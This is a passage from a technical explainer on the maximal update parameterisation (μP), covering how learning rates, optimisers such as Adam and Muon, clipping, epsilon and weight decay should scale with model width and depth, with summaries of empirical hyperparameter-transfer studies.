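μP is easy to implement incorrectly, for example by giving one group of weights the wrong learning rate, and a narrow model may train well despite the mistake. Yang and colleagues propose a test called coordinate checking, which involves training the model for a few steps at several widths and plotting the average entry size of every activation vector against width. If an activation vector's entries grow or shrink steadily with width, something is scaled wrongly.

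In a transformer trained with Adam, the changes in the logits, attention logits and word embeddings over four steps were stable across widths under μP. Under the standard parameterisation, the logits and attention logits grew with width after a single step.

Two correct results can look like errors. If the readout starts with random weights, the initial logits should shrink as 1/√n. If the readout starts at zero, the hidden activations should not change on the first step, so the check has to run for more steps.

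The check measures the activations directly, so it works for all three forms of μP, however the optimiser's learning rates are written. It covers only the first few steps, so it cannot show whether the scaling holds over a long run. The theory has the same limit because it assumes that the number of steps and the dataset stay fixed as the width grows. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that large training runs meet neither condition.

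### Scaling width and depth together

The spectral condition assumes a fixed depth, but large models usually grow deeper as well as wider. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to residual networks in which both the width n and the number of blocks L grow. In the simplest case, each block adds α W₂W₁x to the residual stream x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and α is a fixed multiplier.

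At initialisation, α = 1/√L is enough to keep the stream at order one, because the blocks' updates are independent. Training steps are different. Every block's update lowers the same loss, and Zheng and colleagues assume that the resulting changes to the stream point in similar directions. Their lengths then add up directly, so each of the L blocks may contribute only 1/L. In the norm that measures vectors by RMS size, this gives three requirements:

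- α‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖ is of order 1/L.
- α‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ is of order 1/L.
- α‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ is of order 1/L.

Multiplying the two products that each contain one update, then dividing by the product that contains both, gives α‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, which must therefore also be of order 1/L. If the matrices start with norms of order one, α must be of order 1/L, a stricter limit than stability at initialisation requires.

In a network with 100 blocks, the looser choice gives α = 1/√L = 0.1. If the weights have norm 1, each update must have a norm of at most 0.1 to keep the product of α, one weight matrix and one update at 1/100. The product of α and both updates is then 0.001 per block, or 0.1 over all the blocks. This total shrinks as the network gets deeper, so the part of learning that depends on both matrices changing together fades away. With α = 1/L = 0.01, the updates can have norms of order one, and every kind of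 product adds up to order one over the 100 blocks.

A block with a single matrix has no product of two updates, so the extra limit on α disappears and any starting scale up to 1/√L works. *Tensor Programs VI* analyses such blocks, which is why it can use 1/√L. Zheng and colleagues show that any fixed number of matrices from two upwards leads to 1/L, so 1/L better suits the attention and feed-forward blocks of a transformer.

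By the chain rule, the multiplier also scales the error signal inside a block by α, so the gradient norm of each hidden matrix falls as 1/L but still does not depend on the width. For SGD, the learning rate of these matrices must therefore grow in proportion to L to keep the updates at order one.

Zheng and colleagues derived the condition for a linear network that takes one step on one example, and extended it to nonlinear networks, several steps and small batches under further assumptions. They then trained GPT-2-style models of different widths and depths. With the 1/L scaling, training was stable and settings tuned on small models carried over to larger ones. With the standard parameterisation or the 1/√L version, training was often unstable or the settings did not carry over.

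## Does gradient growth matter with Adam, Muon and gradient clipping?

Gradient growth has little direct effect under Adam or Muon, because both optimisers remove most of the gradient's scale before they update the weights. Under Adam, the learning rates of the hidden and readout matrices still have to fall as the width n grows, because each update multiplies an activation vector with n entries. Muon's learning rate for hidden matrices can stay constant. The gradient's size still affects training through a small constant in Adam's denominator, gradient clipping, and sharpness-aware minimisation.

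### Adam removes the gradient's size but not the sum

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its gradient, and v, the average of its squared gradient. It then moves the weight by

Δw = −η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε, usually around 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m and √v would both be 100 times larger and the step would stay the same. Each weight therefore moves by about η per step, however large its gradient is.

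On the first step with a single example, each weight with a non-zero gradient moves by η, opposite in sign to δᵢxⱼ. If the same example comes through again, pre-activation i changes by η times the sum of all the |xⱼ|. The n terms share a sign, so the sum grows as n. In the ReLU network from the earlier examples, the average |xⱼ| is 0.56, so at η = 0.001 each hidden pre-activation changes by about 0.6 at width 1,024 and 2.3 at width 4,096, compared with a starting size of 1.4.

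With the same learning rate, SGD changed the pre-activations by only 0.03 and 0.06. The change grows as n under Adam but as √n under SGD, because SGD's gradient entries shrink as 1/√n and partly offset the growth of the sum. Adam discards the gradient's size, which removes this offset and makes the hidden layers more sensitive to width.

To keep the change constant as the width n grows, the hidden learning rate has to fall as 1/n. The readout also sums n terms, so its learning rate has to fall as 1/n too. Embeddings, biases and normalisation gains involve no such sum, so their learning rates can stay constant.

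The table gives the largest stable learning rates for weights that start at the standard scale, assuming that updates align fully with activations. The first three rows follow Everett and colleagues.

| Optimiser | What it holds fixed | Input or embedding | Hidden | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | nothing | √n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Adam | the size of each weight's step | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Adafactor | the step relative to the weights | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
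| Muon | the spectral norm of the update | √n | 1 | 1/√n |

Adam's layerwise learning rates are the same under μP without multipliers as under the standard parameterisation, because changing the readout's initial size changes the gradients but not Adam's steps. With these rates, the two parameterisations differ only in the initial size of the readout weights.

### Adafactor's steps follow the size of the weights

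Adafactor normalises the gradient much as Adam does, then multiplies the step by the RMS size of the weight matrix. Hidden weights have an RMS size of 1/√n, so at learning rate η each one moves by about η/√n per step. A pre-activation sums n aligned terms, so it changes by about η√n, and the learning rate has to fall as 1/√n to keep that change the same size as width grows.

*Tensor Programs V* suggests that this milder dependence on width may explain a difference between T5 and GPT-3. Google trained T5 models from 220 million to 11 billion parameters with Adafactor and one set of hyperparameters, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 with Adam and had to lower the learning rate for the larger models.

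With Adafactor, how the readout's learning rate should scale with width depends on the size of its initial weights. Under μP these have size 1/n, so a step with learning rate η changes each weight by η/n. The changes are aligned, so together they change the logits by η, and the learning rate can stay constant as width grows. Everett and colleagues list this rule. For the form of μP without multipliers, Yang and colleagues instead prescribe a readout learning rate that scales as 1/√n, which would make the readout's contribution shrink with width and appears to be a mistake.

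Everett and colleagues tested these rates by adding Adafactor's weight scaling to Adam. In models with 26.8 billion parameters, constant learning rates gave evaluation losses between 2.57 and 2.62 across the four parameterisations. The rates from the fully aligned theory gave 2.61 to 2.77, and the gap widened with model size. But neither rule did better in the width sweeps, where the best base rate drifted about equally under both. Everett and colleagues suggest that weight scaling adds effects beyond the width theory, possibly because the weights change size during training and the steps change with them. Their largest models also trained best at rates close to the stability limit, which fits other reports that Adafactor is brittle.

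### Muon fixes the spectral norm

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 for the hidden matrices of neural networks. Its update can be described with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input directions, a matching output direction for each, and a stretching factor (singular value) for each pair. Muon takes a running average of the gradient, keeps its directions and moves every singular value close to 1. Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon instead uses a few matrix multiplications, which bring the singular values to between about 0.7 and 1.3.

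An update with learning rate η therefore has a spectral norm of about η, however large the gradient was. It changes an activation vector of norm √n by at most about η√n, or η per entry, so the learning rate for hidden layers can stay constant as the network widens.

If the update has full rank, it stretches every direction equally, so each activation vector changes by η times its own length. Under Adam, the size of the change depends on how well the update aligns with the activations.

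For a rectangular matrix, the spectral condition requires a learning rate proportional to √(fan-out/fan-in). *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) derives this rule for Muon. *Extending μP* (2026) reaches the same rule and notes that the first Muon implementation left the factor out. The omission does not change how hidden layers scale, because their factor stays constant as width grows. For example, if a feed-forward block is always four times as wide as the residual stream, the factor is 2 or ½ at every width. The omission would matter for embeddings and readouts, but engineers usually train those with Adam.

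### Why Muon's published width rules differ

Moonshot AI multiplies Muon's update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, so that the hidden matrices can share a learning rate with the layers that Adam trains. An n-by-n update whose singular values are all 1 has a Frobenius norm of √n, so its entries have an RMS size of 1/√n. Multiplying by 0.2√n brings them to 0.2, a typical size for an Adam step before the learning rate is applied.

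Two updates with the same RMS size can have different effects on the activations. Moonshot's Muon update has a spectral norm of 0.2η√n at width n, which is 6.4η at width 1,024 and 12.8η at width 4,096. Zheng and colleagues therefore derive a hidden-layer learning rate that scales as 1/√n for this variant. An Adam update with entries of the same size concentrates on a few directions, so its spectral norm grows as n and its learning rate must scale as 1/n.

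The table compares four published combinations for a square hidden matrix.

| Source | Fixed factor | Learning rate | Spectral norm of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 1 | constant | constant |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.2√n | 1/√n | constant |
| Essential AI | 0.2√n | 1/n | falls as 1/√n |
| Yi | proportional to √n | constant | grows as √n |

The first two rows describe the same scaling of the weights. Only the fixed factor and the learning rate trade places.

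The third comes from *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025), which applies Adam's μP rule on top of Moonshot's factor and reports good hyperparameter transfer up to 3.7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues call this rule incorrect, and their experiments support them. Lowering Muon's hidden learning rate as 1/n reduced its advantage over AdamW in a 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 1.4 times to below 1.1 times. However, they left out Moonshot's factor, so their update shrank faster than Essential AI's does.

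Essential AI's result is compatible with an incorrect exponent. Its models ranged in width from 256 to 2,560, and the mismatch over that range is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The team also repeated its search on a finer grid each time it doubled the width, which could have compensated for part of the error.

*MuCon* (Yi, 2026) keeps a factor proportional to √n and does not lower the learning rate to compensate. It also caps the singular values at a threshold instead of setting them all to 1. Values below the threshold stay as they are, so the gradient's size matters again in those directions.

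*On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) describes the question as unsettled. It contrasts the constant rule with industrial practice, which multiplies Muon's update by √n times the learning rate tuned for AdamW. If AdamW's rate falls as 1/n, this multiplier falls as 1/√n, as in Essential AI's rule. The paper notes that this scaling matches the worst-case growth of the loss surface's curvature with width.

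The training evidence favours a constant spectral norm. Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models at widths up to 4,096 with Moonshot's variant of Muon. The best base learning rate barely changed with width under their 1/√n rule but shifted substantially under the standard parameterisation.

### When updates spread over many directions

Some optimisers apply Muon's idea and then normalise the size of the update's entries again. AdaMuon, for example, runs Adam on Muon's output. In the infinite-width theory, such an update should need a learning rate proportional to 1/n, because its stable rank (a measure of how many directions it effectively uses) stays bounded as the width grows. Qiu and colleagues found that as width grew from 128 to 4,096, the best base rate under this rule rose instead of staying constant, and the changes in the activations late in training shrank.

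They trace the drift to the stable rank. A batch for a language model can contain millions of tokens, so the width, not the batch size, limits the rank, and these optimisers are designed to enlarge the gradient's weak directions. For entries of a given size, the spectral norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the stable rank. If the stable rank reaches 100, the update's spectral norm is a tenth of what the theory assumes.

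Qiu and colleagues tested two remedies. One measures the spectral norm of each update and rescales the update, which takes two matrix-vector multiplications per layer. The other splits the matrix into blocks of a fixed size, such as 128 by 128, and processes each block separately, which limits how much the behaviour can change with width. Both made the best learning rate more stable.

### Adam's ε

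Adam's step size is nearly independent of the gradient's size only while the gradient is much larger than ε. If a weight's gradient is constant with magnitude g, Adam moves the weight by η · g/(g + ε) per step, where η is the learning rate. The step is about 91% of η when g is ten times ε, and half of η when the two are equal.

What matters here is the size of the gradient's entries, not the gradient norm, and the entries of a hidden gradient shrink with width in all four parameterisations. Suppose they are ten times ε at width 1,024. At width 16,384 they would be:

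| Parameterisation | Entries shrink as | Entry size at width 16,384 | Step as a share of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1/√n | 2.5 ε | 71% |
| NTP and μP | 1/n | 0.63 ε | 38% |
| Mean-field | n^(−3/2) | 0.16 ε | 14% |

Everett and colleagues cite Wortsman and colleagues, who saw gradients in standard models approach 10⁻⁸ at 1.2 billion parameters. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.6-billion-parameter model.

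Everett and colleagues tested a smaller ε, a separate ε for each layer, and a version of Adam without ε. These remedies helped mean-field networks most, as expected from the table, and the benefit grew with model size. A constant ε still needs tuning, because too small a value made training unstable.

Everett and colleagues' ε-free version of Adam, Adam-atan2, replaces the ratio m/√v with its arctangent. The arctangent is almost equal to the ratio when the ratio is small, and it never exceeds π/2, so a tiny denominator cannot produce a huge step. The atan2 function also returns a value when m and √v are both zero. For standard models of up to a billion parameters, they consider the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ probably acceptable.

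For μP, Yang and colleagues recommend scaling ε as 1/n, or as 1/n² in implementations that add it to v before taking the square root. In the form of μP with a readout multiplier, every layer's gradient entries shrink as 1/n, so this rule matches them exactly. In the other two forms, some entries shrink more slowly or not at all, so the rule makes ε smaller than necessary, which usually does no harm. For networks that also grow deeper, Yi lists a rule that divides ε in the residual blocks by the depth L as well, because the 1/L multiplier on each block shrinks the gradients inside it.

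### Clipping by the global norm

Training code often clips gradients to limit the damage from an occasional very large one. If the norm of the gradient over all parameters exceeds a threshold, the code scales the whole gradient down so that its norm equals the threshold.

Under the standard parameterisation, the global gradient norm grows as √n, so a fixed threshold clips wide networks more often and more strongly. In the ReLU network with ten hidden layers, the norm for one example is 115 at width 1,024 and 210 at width 4,096. A threshold of 100 multiplies the gradient by 0.87 in the narrower network and by 0.48 in the wider one. Once the norm exceeds the threshold at every step, SGD with a fixed learning rate has an effective rate that falls as 1/√n.

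Clipping can help or harm training. Haas and colleagues found that hidden layers learn stably under cross-entropy when the learning rate scales as 1/√n, so clipping may keep a wide network from diverging at a fixed rate. But if the engineer has already scaled the rate as 1/√n, clipping makes the effective rate scale as 1/n, and the hidden layers barely learn. The effect fades as the loss falls, because the gradients shrink and fewer steps reach the threshold.

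Clipping matters with Adam or Muon because it scales gradients by different factors at different steps, so a large gradient counts for less in the running averages. Scaling every gradient by the same factor would change almost nothing. In a wide standard network, a fixed threshold clips the gradient at nearly every step, so nearly every batch's gradient enters the averages with the same norm.

### Is a constant threshold right for μP?

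Yang and colleagues state that a clipping threshold that does not change with width is compatible with all three forms of μP, for both SGD and Adam. To check this, the table applies the gradient norms derived in the previous section to the ten-layer ReLU network with a base width of 1,024, at which all the forms coincide. The totals are calculated from those norms, not taken from published measurements.

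| Form | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 | Width 65,536 | Growth at large width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, for comparison | 115 | 210 | 811 | √n |
| μP, no multipliers | 115 | 119 | 273 | √n |
| μP, readout multiplier | 115 | 101 | 96 | constant |
| μP, one learning rate | 115 | 115 | 115 | constant |

A constant threshold suits the last two forms. In the form without multipliers, the readout's gradient norm grows as √n and eventually dominates the total. Under SGD, clipping would then reduce every layer's update by a factor of √n, and training would change the hidden activations less and less as the width grows, which μP is meant to prevent.

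The problem is mild at ordinary sizes, since the total rises by only 3% between widths 1,024 and 4,096, and it is milder still in deep networks. With 100 hidden layers, the readout would outweigh the rest only beyond a width of about 100,000. Adam cancels most of the effect, so Yang and colleagues' statement holds in practice with Adam.

To get the same clipping in all three forms, an engineer can multiply each layer's squared gradient norm by that layer's SGD learning rate before summing, because this product doesn't depend on the form.

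### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low at nearby points too. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ, the perturbation radius, in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Usually one ρ is set for the whole network, so how far the perturbation moves each layer depends on that layer's gradient norm relative to the global gradient norm.

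Haas, Xu, Cevher and Vankadara found in *μP²* (2024) that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with one global perturbation radius effectively perturbs only the last layer as the width grows, even with the best hyperparameters.

This is because only the readout's gradient norm grows with width in the μP form without multipliers, so nearly all of the distance ρ goes to the readout. The readout perturbation multiplies an activation vector of norm √n and changes the logits by ρ√n, so ρ has to shrink as 1/√n to keep that change bounded. A hidden matrix then receives a perturbation of norm 1/n, which changes its output by about 1/n of the output's norm. At width 4,096 that is about 0.02%, before constant factors.

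Their remedy scales the perturbation separately for each layer, so that the resulting change in activations does not depend on width. In experiments with MLPs, residual networks and vision transformers, the best combination of learning rate and radius then carried over from small models to large ones. By the same arithmetic, the μP form with one learning rate should need no separate scaling, because all its gradient norms are of order one and its fixed multipliers turn equal shares of ρ into perturbations of the right size for each layer.

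## Do wide networks behave as predicted, and is μP needed?

The main practical promise of the maximal update parameterisation (μP) is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning a narrow model and reusing its settings on a wide one. If a training step changes the activations by the same amount at every width, the learning rate that suits a small model should also suit a large one. The savings can be large because a laboratory can afford hundreds of trial runs of a small model but not of its largest one.

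*Tensor Programs V* reported the first large tests in 2022. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, which then beat its published results. They also copied settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, and the large model outperformed the published GPT-3 of the same size.

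These results show that the copied settings were good, but not that they were the best for the large model. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, makes this point and adds that the GPT-3 runs differed from their baselines in numerical precision, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Testing this directly requires training the large model at several learning rates and checking whether the small model's best rate is also best for the large model.

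### Sweeps up to 10 billion parameters

Lingle ran that test on transformers trained with AdamW. The largest experiment used models of four widths, each trained for 90,000 steps on the same 190 billion tokens, with learning rates scaled by the μP rules from a shared base rate. The table gives the validation losses.

| Width | Parameters, without embeddings | Base rate 0.0039 | Base rate 0.016 | Base rate 0.063 |
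|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
| 512 | 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 2,048 | 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 8,192 | 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

The middle rate gave the lowest loss at every width, so tuning the smallest model would have found the best rate on this grid for one with about 4,000 times as many parameters. But the grid is coarse, and the two higher rates give almost the same loss at 10 billion parameters. A parabola through each row's three losses puts the best rate about 2.4 times higher at width 8,192 than at width 128. Lingle also saw a slight drift with a finer grid. Ignoring the drift would have raised the loss only slightly here, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

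By contrast, a separate experiment with the standard parameterisation (SP) found that the best learning rate fell as width grew. The models had 24 layers, all trained at the same rate. The best rate was 0.016 at width 128, a quarter of that at width 512 and a sixteenth at width 2,048. When the widest model used the narrowest model's best rate, its loss was 7.2 instead of 2.7.

Lingle also changed one design choice at a time in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The learning rate still transferred with biases, a cosine schedule, two newer activation functions, shared attention keys and values, and batches four times smaller or larger. It failed to transfer reliably in three cases:

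- The normalisation layers had trainable gains.
- Attention scores used the usual division by √d, where d is the size of each head's query vector.
- AdamW applied weight decay in the form that PyTorch uses.

The divisor's scaling cannot explain the attention failure, because d was 128 at every width. Averaging over three random seeds did not restore transfer, but averaging and also switching to 32-bit precision did. Rounding errors in the narrow models may therefore explain part of the failure.

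### Can the standard parameterisation transfer too?

The 2022 comparison gave μP separate learning rates for different layers and SP a single one, so it changed several things at once. Everett and colleagues tested these changes separately in transformers of fourteen widths, from 128 to 16,384, with 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They gave each layer type a learning rate with its own width exponent and constant factor. They tuned the constants at width 1,024 and reused them at every other width.

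With Adam, the best base rate then hardly changed with width for SP, the neural tangent parameterisation (NTP) or μP. The leftover exponent was −0.02 for NTP and −0.06 for μP. The mean-field exponent was 0.26, probably because of Adam's ε. The table shows the best evaluation loss of the 26.8-billion-parameter models.

| | One rate for all layers | Separate rates, default constants | Separate rates, tuned constants |
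|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| NTP | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

Everett and colleagues argue that the 2022 experiment in effect compared μP from the last column with SP from the first. In that comparison, μP does better by 0.026. When both have separate learning rates and tuned constants, SP does better by 0.027. An SP model with 15.3 billion parameters also beat the μP model with 26.8 billion.

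The best-performing setup is SP with μP's learning rates for Adam, which are constant for the embedding and proportional to 1/n for the hidden and readout matrices, where n is the width. It differs from μP only in having SP's larger readout weights, so the experiment is evidence for μP's learning rates and against its small readout.

No parameterisation was best for every optimiser. The best loss overall, 2.566, came from NTP with Adam plus weight scaling and learning rates that did not change with width. The models trained on about 6.6 billion tokens, only a quarter of a token per parameter for the largest. A laboratory would normally use far more data for a model of that size, so the ranking might change in a full training run.

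### The same recipe on images

In theory, this recipe's larger readout weights make the logits grow with width, and Haas and colleagues observed this at moderate widths on CIFAR-10. In single-pass training of MLPs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, the recipe's best learning rate fell with width under both SGD and Adam. The largest stable rate stayed constant, as their theory predicts. They do not know why the best rate fell below it, but they still recommend μP's learning rates.

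Other evidence favours the recipe. Lingle gave the μP transformers SP's larger readout weights, and the learning rate still transferred. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with Adam, the best learning rate under SP drifted with width. Raising the first layer's rate to match μP removed most of the drift, while shrinking the readout's starting weights had little effect. Their networks had no normalisation layers, so SP with the raised first-layer rate is the same recipe that failed for Haas and colleagues. Image data alone therefore cannot explain that failure. The two studies also differed in architecture and length of training.

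The choice of parameterisation matters more with squared error than with cross-entropy. Haas and colleagues trained eight-layer MLPs with SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that cross-entropy performed far better than squared error under SP, but that the gap was much smaller under μP. This fits their explanation that cross-entropy lets SP networks tolerate growing logits.

### Four differences and sixteen combinations

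If SP with the right learning rates can match μP, some of μP's rules may be unnecessary. Kalra and Barkeshli tested these rules one by one in GPT-style transformers trained with AdamW, where SP and μP differ in four ways.

| | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Variance of the readout's starting weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate of the normalisation gains | 1/n | constant |
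| Divisor of the attention scores | √d | d |

Their version of SP builds the factor of 1/n into its single learning rate. They trained all sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no choices at eight widths from 128 to 2,048, with 20 learning rates and eight weight decay strengths. The models had 12 blocks and up to about a billion parameters, and each trained for 10,000 steps in the main experiments.

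To compare the combinations, they needed a measure of how well a learning rate transfers. They modelled the final loss as

L(ν, n) = L∞ + A n^(−α) + ½ C n^γ (ν − ν∞ − B n^(−β))²,

where ν is the logarithm of the base learning rate. The first two terms give the best loss at width n, which approaches L∞ as the model widens. The last term is the penalty for missing the best rate, which itself settles towards ν∞. Three measures follow from this formula:

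- The predictability error is the mean squared gap between the measured losses and the fitted formula. A large value means that small models are a poor guide to large ones.
- The asymptotic loss gap is how much worse L∞ is than the best L∞ among all combinations.
- The robustness exponent κ = α − 2β + γ describes how much a mistake in the learning rate costs as the model grows.

If an engineer extrapolates the best learning rate from narrow models, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−β), so the penalty scales as n^(γ−2β). The loss that further widening could still remove shrinks as n^(−α). The ratio of the penalty to this remaining loss therefore scales as n^κ. If κ is −1, the ratio falls 16-fold when the width grows 16-fold, and if κ is positive, the penalty grows relative to the remaining loss as models get wider.

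The researchers capped the fitted exponents at 2 and assumed fast convergence wherever the best rate barely changed, so the sign of κ is more informative than its size.

### The embedding's learning rate

SP and μP were closer than the theory suggests. Both had a best learning rate that settled to a constant, similar losses at large width, and a strongly negative κ (−3.5 for SP and −2.6 for μP). But SP's training runs were unstable, which made its predictability error about three times larger than μP's. The table shows what happened when Kalra and Barkeshli changed one rule at a time, starting from either SP or μP.

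| Rule changed | Added to SP | Removed from μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | matches μP on all three measures | instabilities return |
| Readout starting variance | almost no effect | unstable at small widths, robust at larger ones |
| Learning rate of the gains | predictability error about 10 times larger, but the best loss at large width | almost no effect |
| Attention divisor | κ rises to 0.5 | κ rises to 0.9 |

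Changing only the embedding learning rate gave SP nearly all of μP's benefit. The attention results resemble Lingle's failure with the √d divisor. Lingle's training recovered at higher precision, so a numerical cause is plausible in both studies.

Kalra and Barkeshli changed the embedding's learning rate partway through training. Cutting it in a μP model slowed learning at once, and a loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 remained after 10,000 steps. Earlier cuts left larger gaps. Raising it early in an SP model removed the instabilities and lowered the loss. Freezing the embedding at its random starting values hurt μP at every width, while in SP the frozen and normal models converged at large widths, as one would expect if a wide SP model hardly trains its embedding.

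Part of the benefit may come from a constant factor rather than the width exponent. As described, the change multiplies the embedding's learning rate by the width, so even at width 128 that rate is 128 times higher relative to the hidden layers' than before. Everett and colleagues found that tuning the constants improved both SP and μP at every size. An experiment could separate the two effects by changing the embedding's exponent while keeping its learning rate at the narrowest width unchanged.

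Kalra and Barkeshli find that models that share one matrix between the embedding and the readout need a multiplier of 1/n on the output, as in the readout-multiplier form of μP, in addition to the constant embedding rate.

### What this means for explanations based on norms

The embedding result arises because an embedding, unlike a hidden matrix, does not sum over the width, so lowering its learning rate in proportion to 1/n leaves it almost untrained. The growth of gradient norms cannot explain the result, because the gradient of an embedding vector doesn't grow with width, and Adam discards most of the gradient's size anyway.

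Under the 1/n rule, an Adam learning rate of 0.001 at width 1,024 would become 0.0000625 at width 16,384. Over 10,000 steps in the same direction, an embedding entry with a starting size of about 1 could move by about 10 in the narrow model but only about 0.6 in the wide one.

This supports the theory's account of how activations change, because requiring the embedding to change by the same amount at every width gives the right learning rate. The evidence for the other rules is weaker. In theory, the normalisation gains also need a learning rate that does not depend on width, for the same reason. But in these transformers such a rate either made no difference or made training less stable, and Lingle's models transferred better without trainable gains.

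The readout rule, unlike the embedding rule, depends on an assumption about alignment. The initial readout weights affect the change in the logits only through their alignment with the change in the last hidden activations, and the strength of that alignment is disputed. Kalra and Barkeshli also point to warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Larger readout weights make the loss surface more sharply curved at first, and warmup moves the model into flatter regions before the learning rate peaks.

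Nobody has explained why training the embedding too slowly makes a model unstable. Norm arguments predict instability only when a layer moves too far in one step.

### What the proof of transfer covers

Width-independent updates do not automatically mean a width-independent best learning rate. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, defines transfer precisely: the best rate for a network of width n must converge to a fixed number above zero as n grows. The proof covers a deep linear network,

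f(x) = Vᵀ W_L ⋯ W_1 W_0 x,

trained by full-batch gradient descent with squared error on a fixed dataset. Only the L middle matrices learn. W_0 and V keep their starting values.

After one step with learning rate η, the output is a polynomial in η:

f₁ = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L.

Under μP the coefficient φ_k shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2), so only φ₁ remains in a very wide network. The loss is then quadratic in η, with one minimum. For a single example with target y, inputs of RMS size 1 and a starting output near zero, φ₁ approaches Ly, so the best learning rate approaches 1/L, which doesn't depend on width. A very wide network with ten trained matrices would therefore fit the example in one step at η = 0.1.

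The coefficient φ₁ is the output error times the sum of the squared norms of the output's gradients with respect to the trained matrices. Under μP these norms stay constant as the network widens. Under SP the squared norms grow as n, so the best learning rate falls as 1/n. For this network, whether the learning rate transfers depends on how the gradient norms grow with width.

Hayou states that the best learning rate diverges under NTP. But with the usual NTP multipliers, the sum of squared gradient norms is of order one at every width, which would make the best first-step learning rate constant under NTP too. One-step transfer alone is therefore weak evidence that a network learns features.

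Hayou also proved that, for one step, the best learning rate approaches its limit with an error of order 1/√n. According to Kalra and Barkeshli's summary of the theorem, the proof for later steps also assumes that the loss has a single best learning rate, and it does not show how fast that rate converges.

The linear network leaves out much of what matters in practice, including nonlinearity, normalisation, attention and Adam. Its input layer is also not trained, although the transformer experiments found most of the benefit there. Hayou says that the results extend to trainable first and last layers. Kalra and Barkeshli regard a proof for general networks as an open problem.

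### Long training and weight decay

The theory assumes a fixed number of steps. This matters because practical runs take tens of thousands of steps at widths of a few thousand, which is long enough for training to erase most of the starting weights.

Weight decay speeds this up. In PyTorch's version of AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Each step also moves the weight by about η, in varying directions, which adds about η² to its mean square. These effects balance when the mean square is about η/(2λ). A typical weight then has a size proportional to √(η/λ), whatever its starting value, and each step changes it by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ).

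μP divides the learning rate of a hidden matrix by 16 when the model becomes 16 times wider. If λ stays the same, ηλ is also 16 times smaller. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the narrow model keeps 37% of its starting weights after 10,000 steps, while the wide one keeps 94%. In the long run, its relative updates are also four times smaller. An alternative, independent weight decay, raises λ by the factor that lowers η, which keeps both figures the same at every width.

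Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, trained LLaMA-style models of up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and found that learning rates transferred well only with the independent version of weight decay. This is surprising because constant λ is the version that preserves μP's scaling throughout training. They used SP's starting weights with a separate learning rate for each layer, so the result concerns μP's learning rates rather than its readout.

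They explain it by writing the relative change in a layer's output as a product:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (update alignment / weight alignment) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The two alignments measure how strongly the update and the weights each act on the layer's inputs, relative to their size. Random initial weights have an alignment of about 1/√n, and μP assumes that the update's alignment does not depend on width. The ratio of the update's alignment to the weights' should therefore grow as √n, and smaller relative updates in wide models should cancel this growth. In Kosson and colleagues' runs, this held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths they compared, so equal changes in the output required equal relative updates, which independent weight decay provides.

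They trace the fall in alignment to batches that are large relative to the width. An update that averages the gradients of many tokens cannot line up with all of their activation vectors. This resembles Qiu and colleagues' finding that some optimisers' updates spread over more directions than the theory assumes. The alignment figures depend on the choice of norm, which is part of the dispute between Everett's and Haas's teams. But Kosson and colleagues measured the relative change in the output directly, and it matched across widths only with independent weight decay.

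On this account, μP mostly acts as a hidden warmup. It keeps the relative updates of wide models small at first, and weight decay later removes the difference. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace μP's scaling with a stronger explicit warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that μP needs warmup. When warmup lasted only 1% to 5% of the run, the loss curves were too noisy to extrapolate. At 10%, the best learning rates agreed much better across widths.

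### How much should weight decay grow with width?

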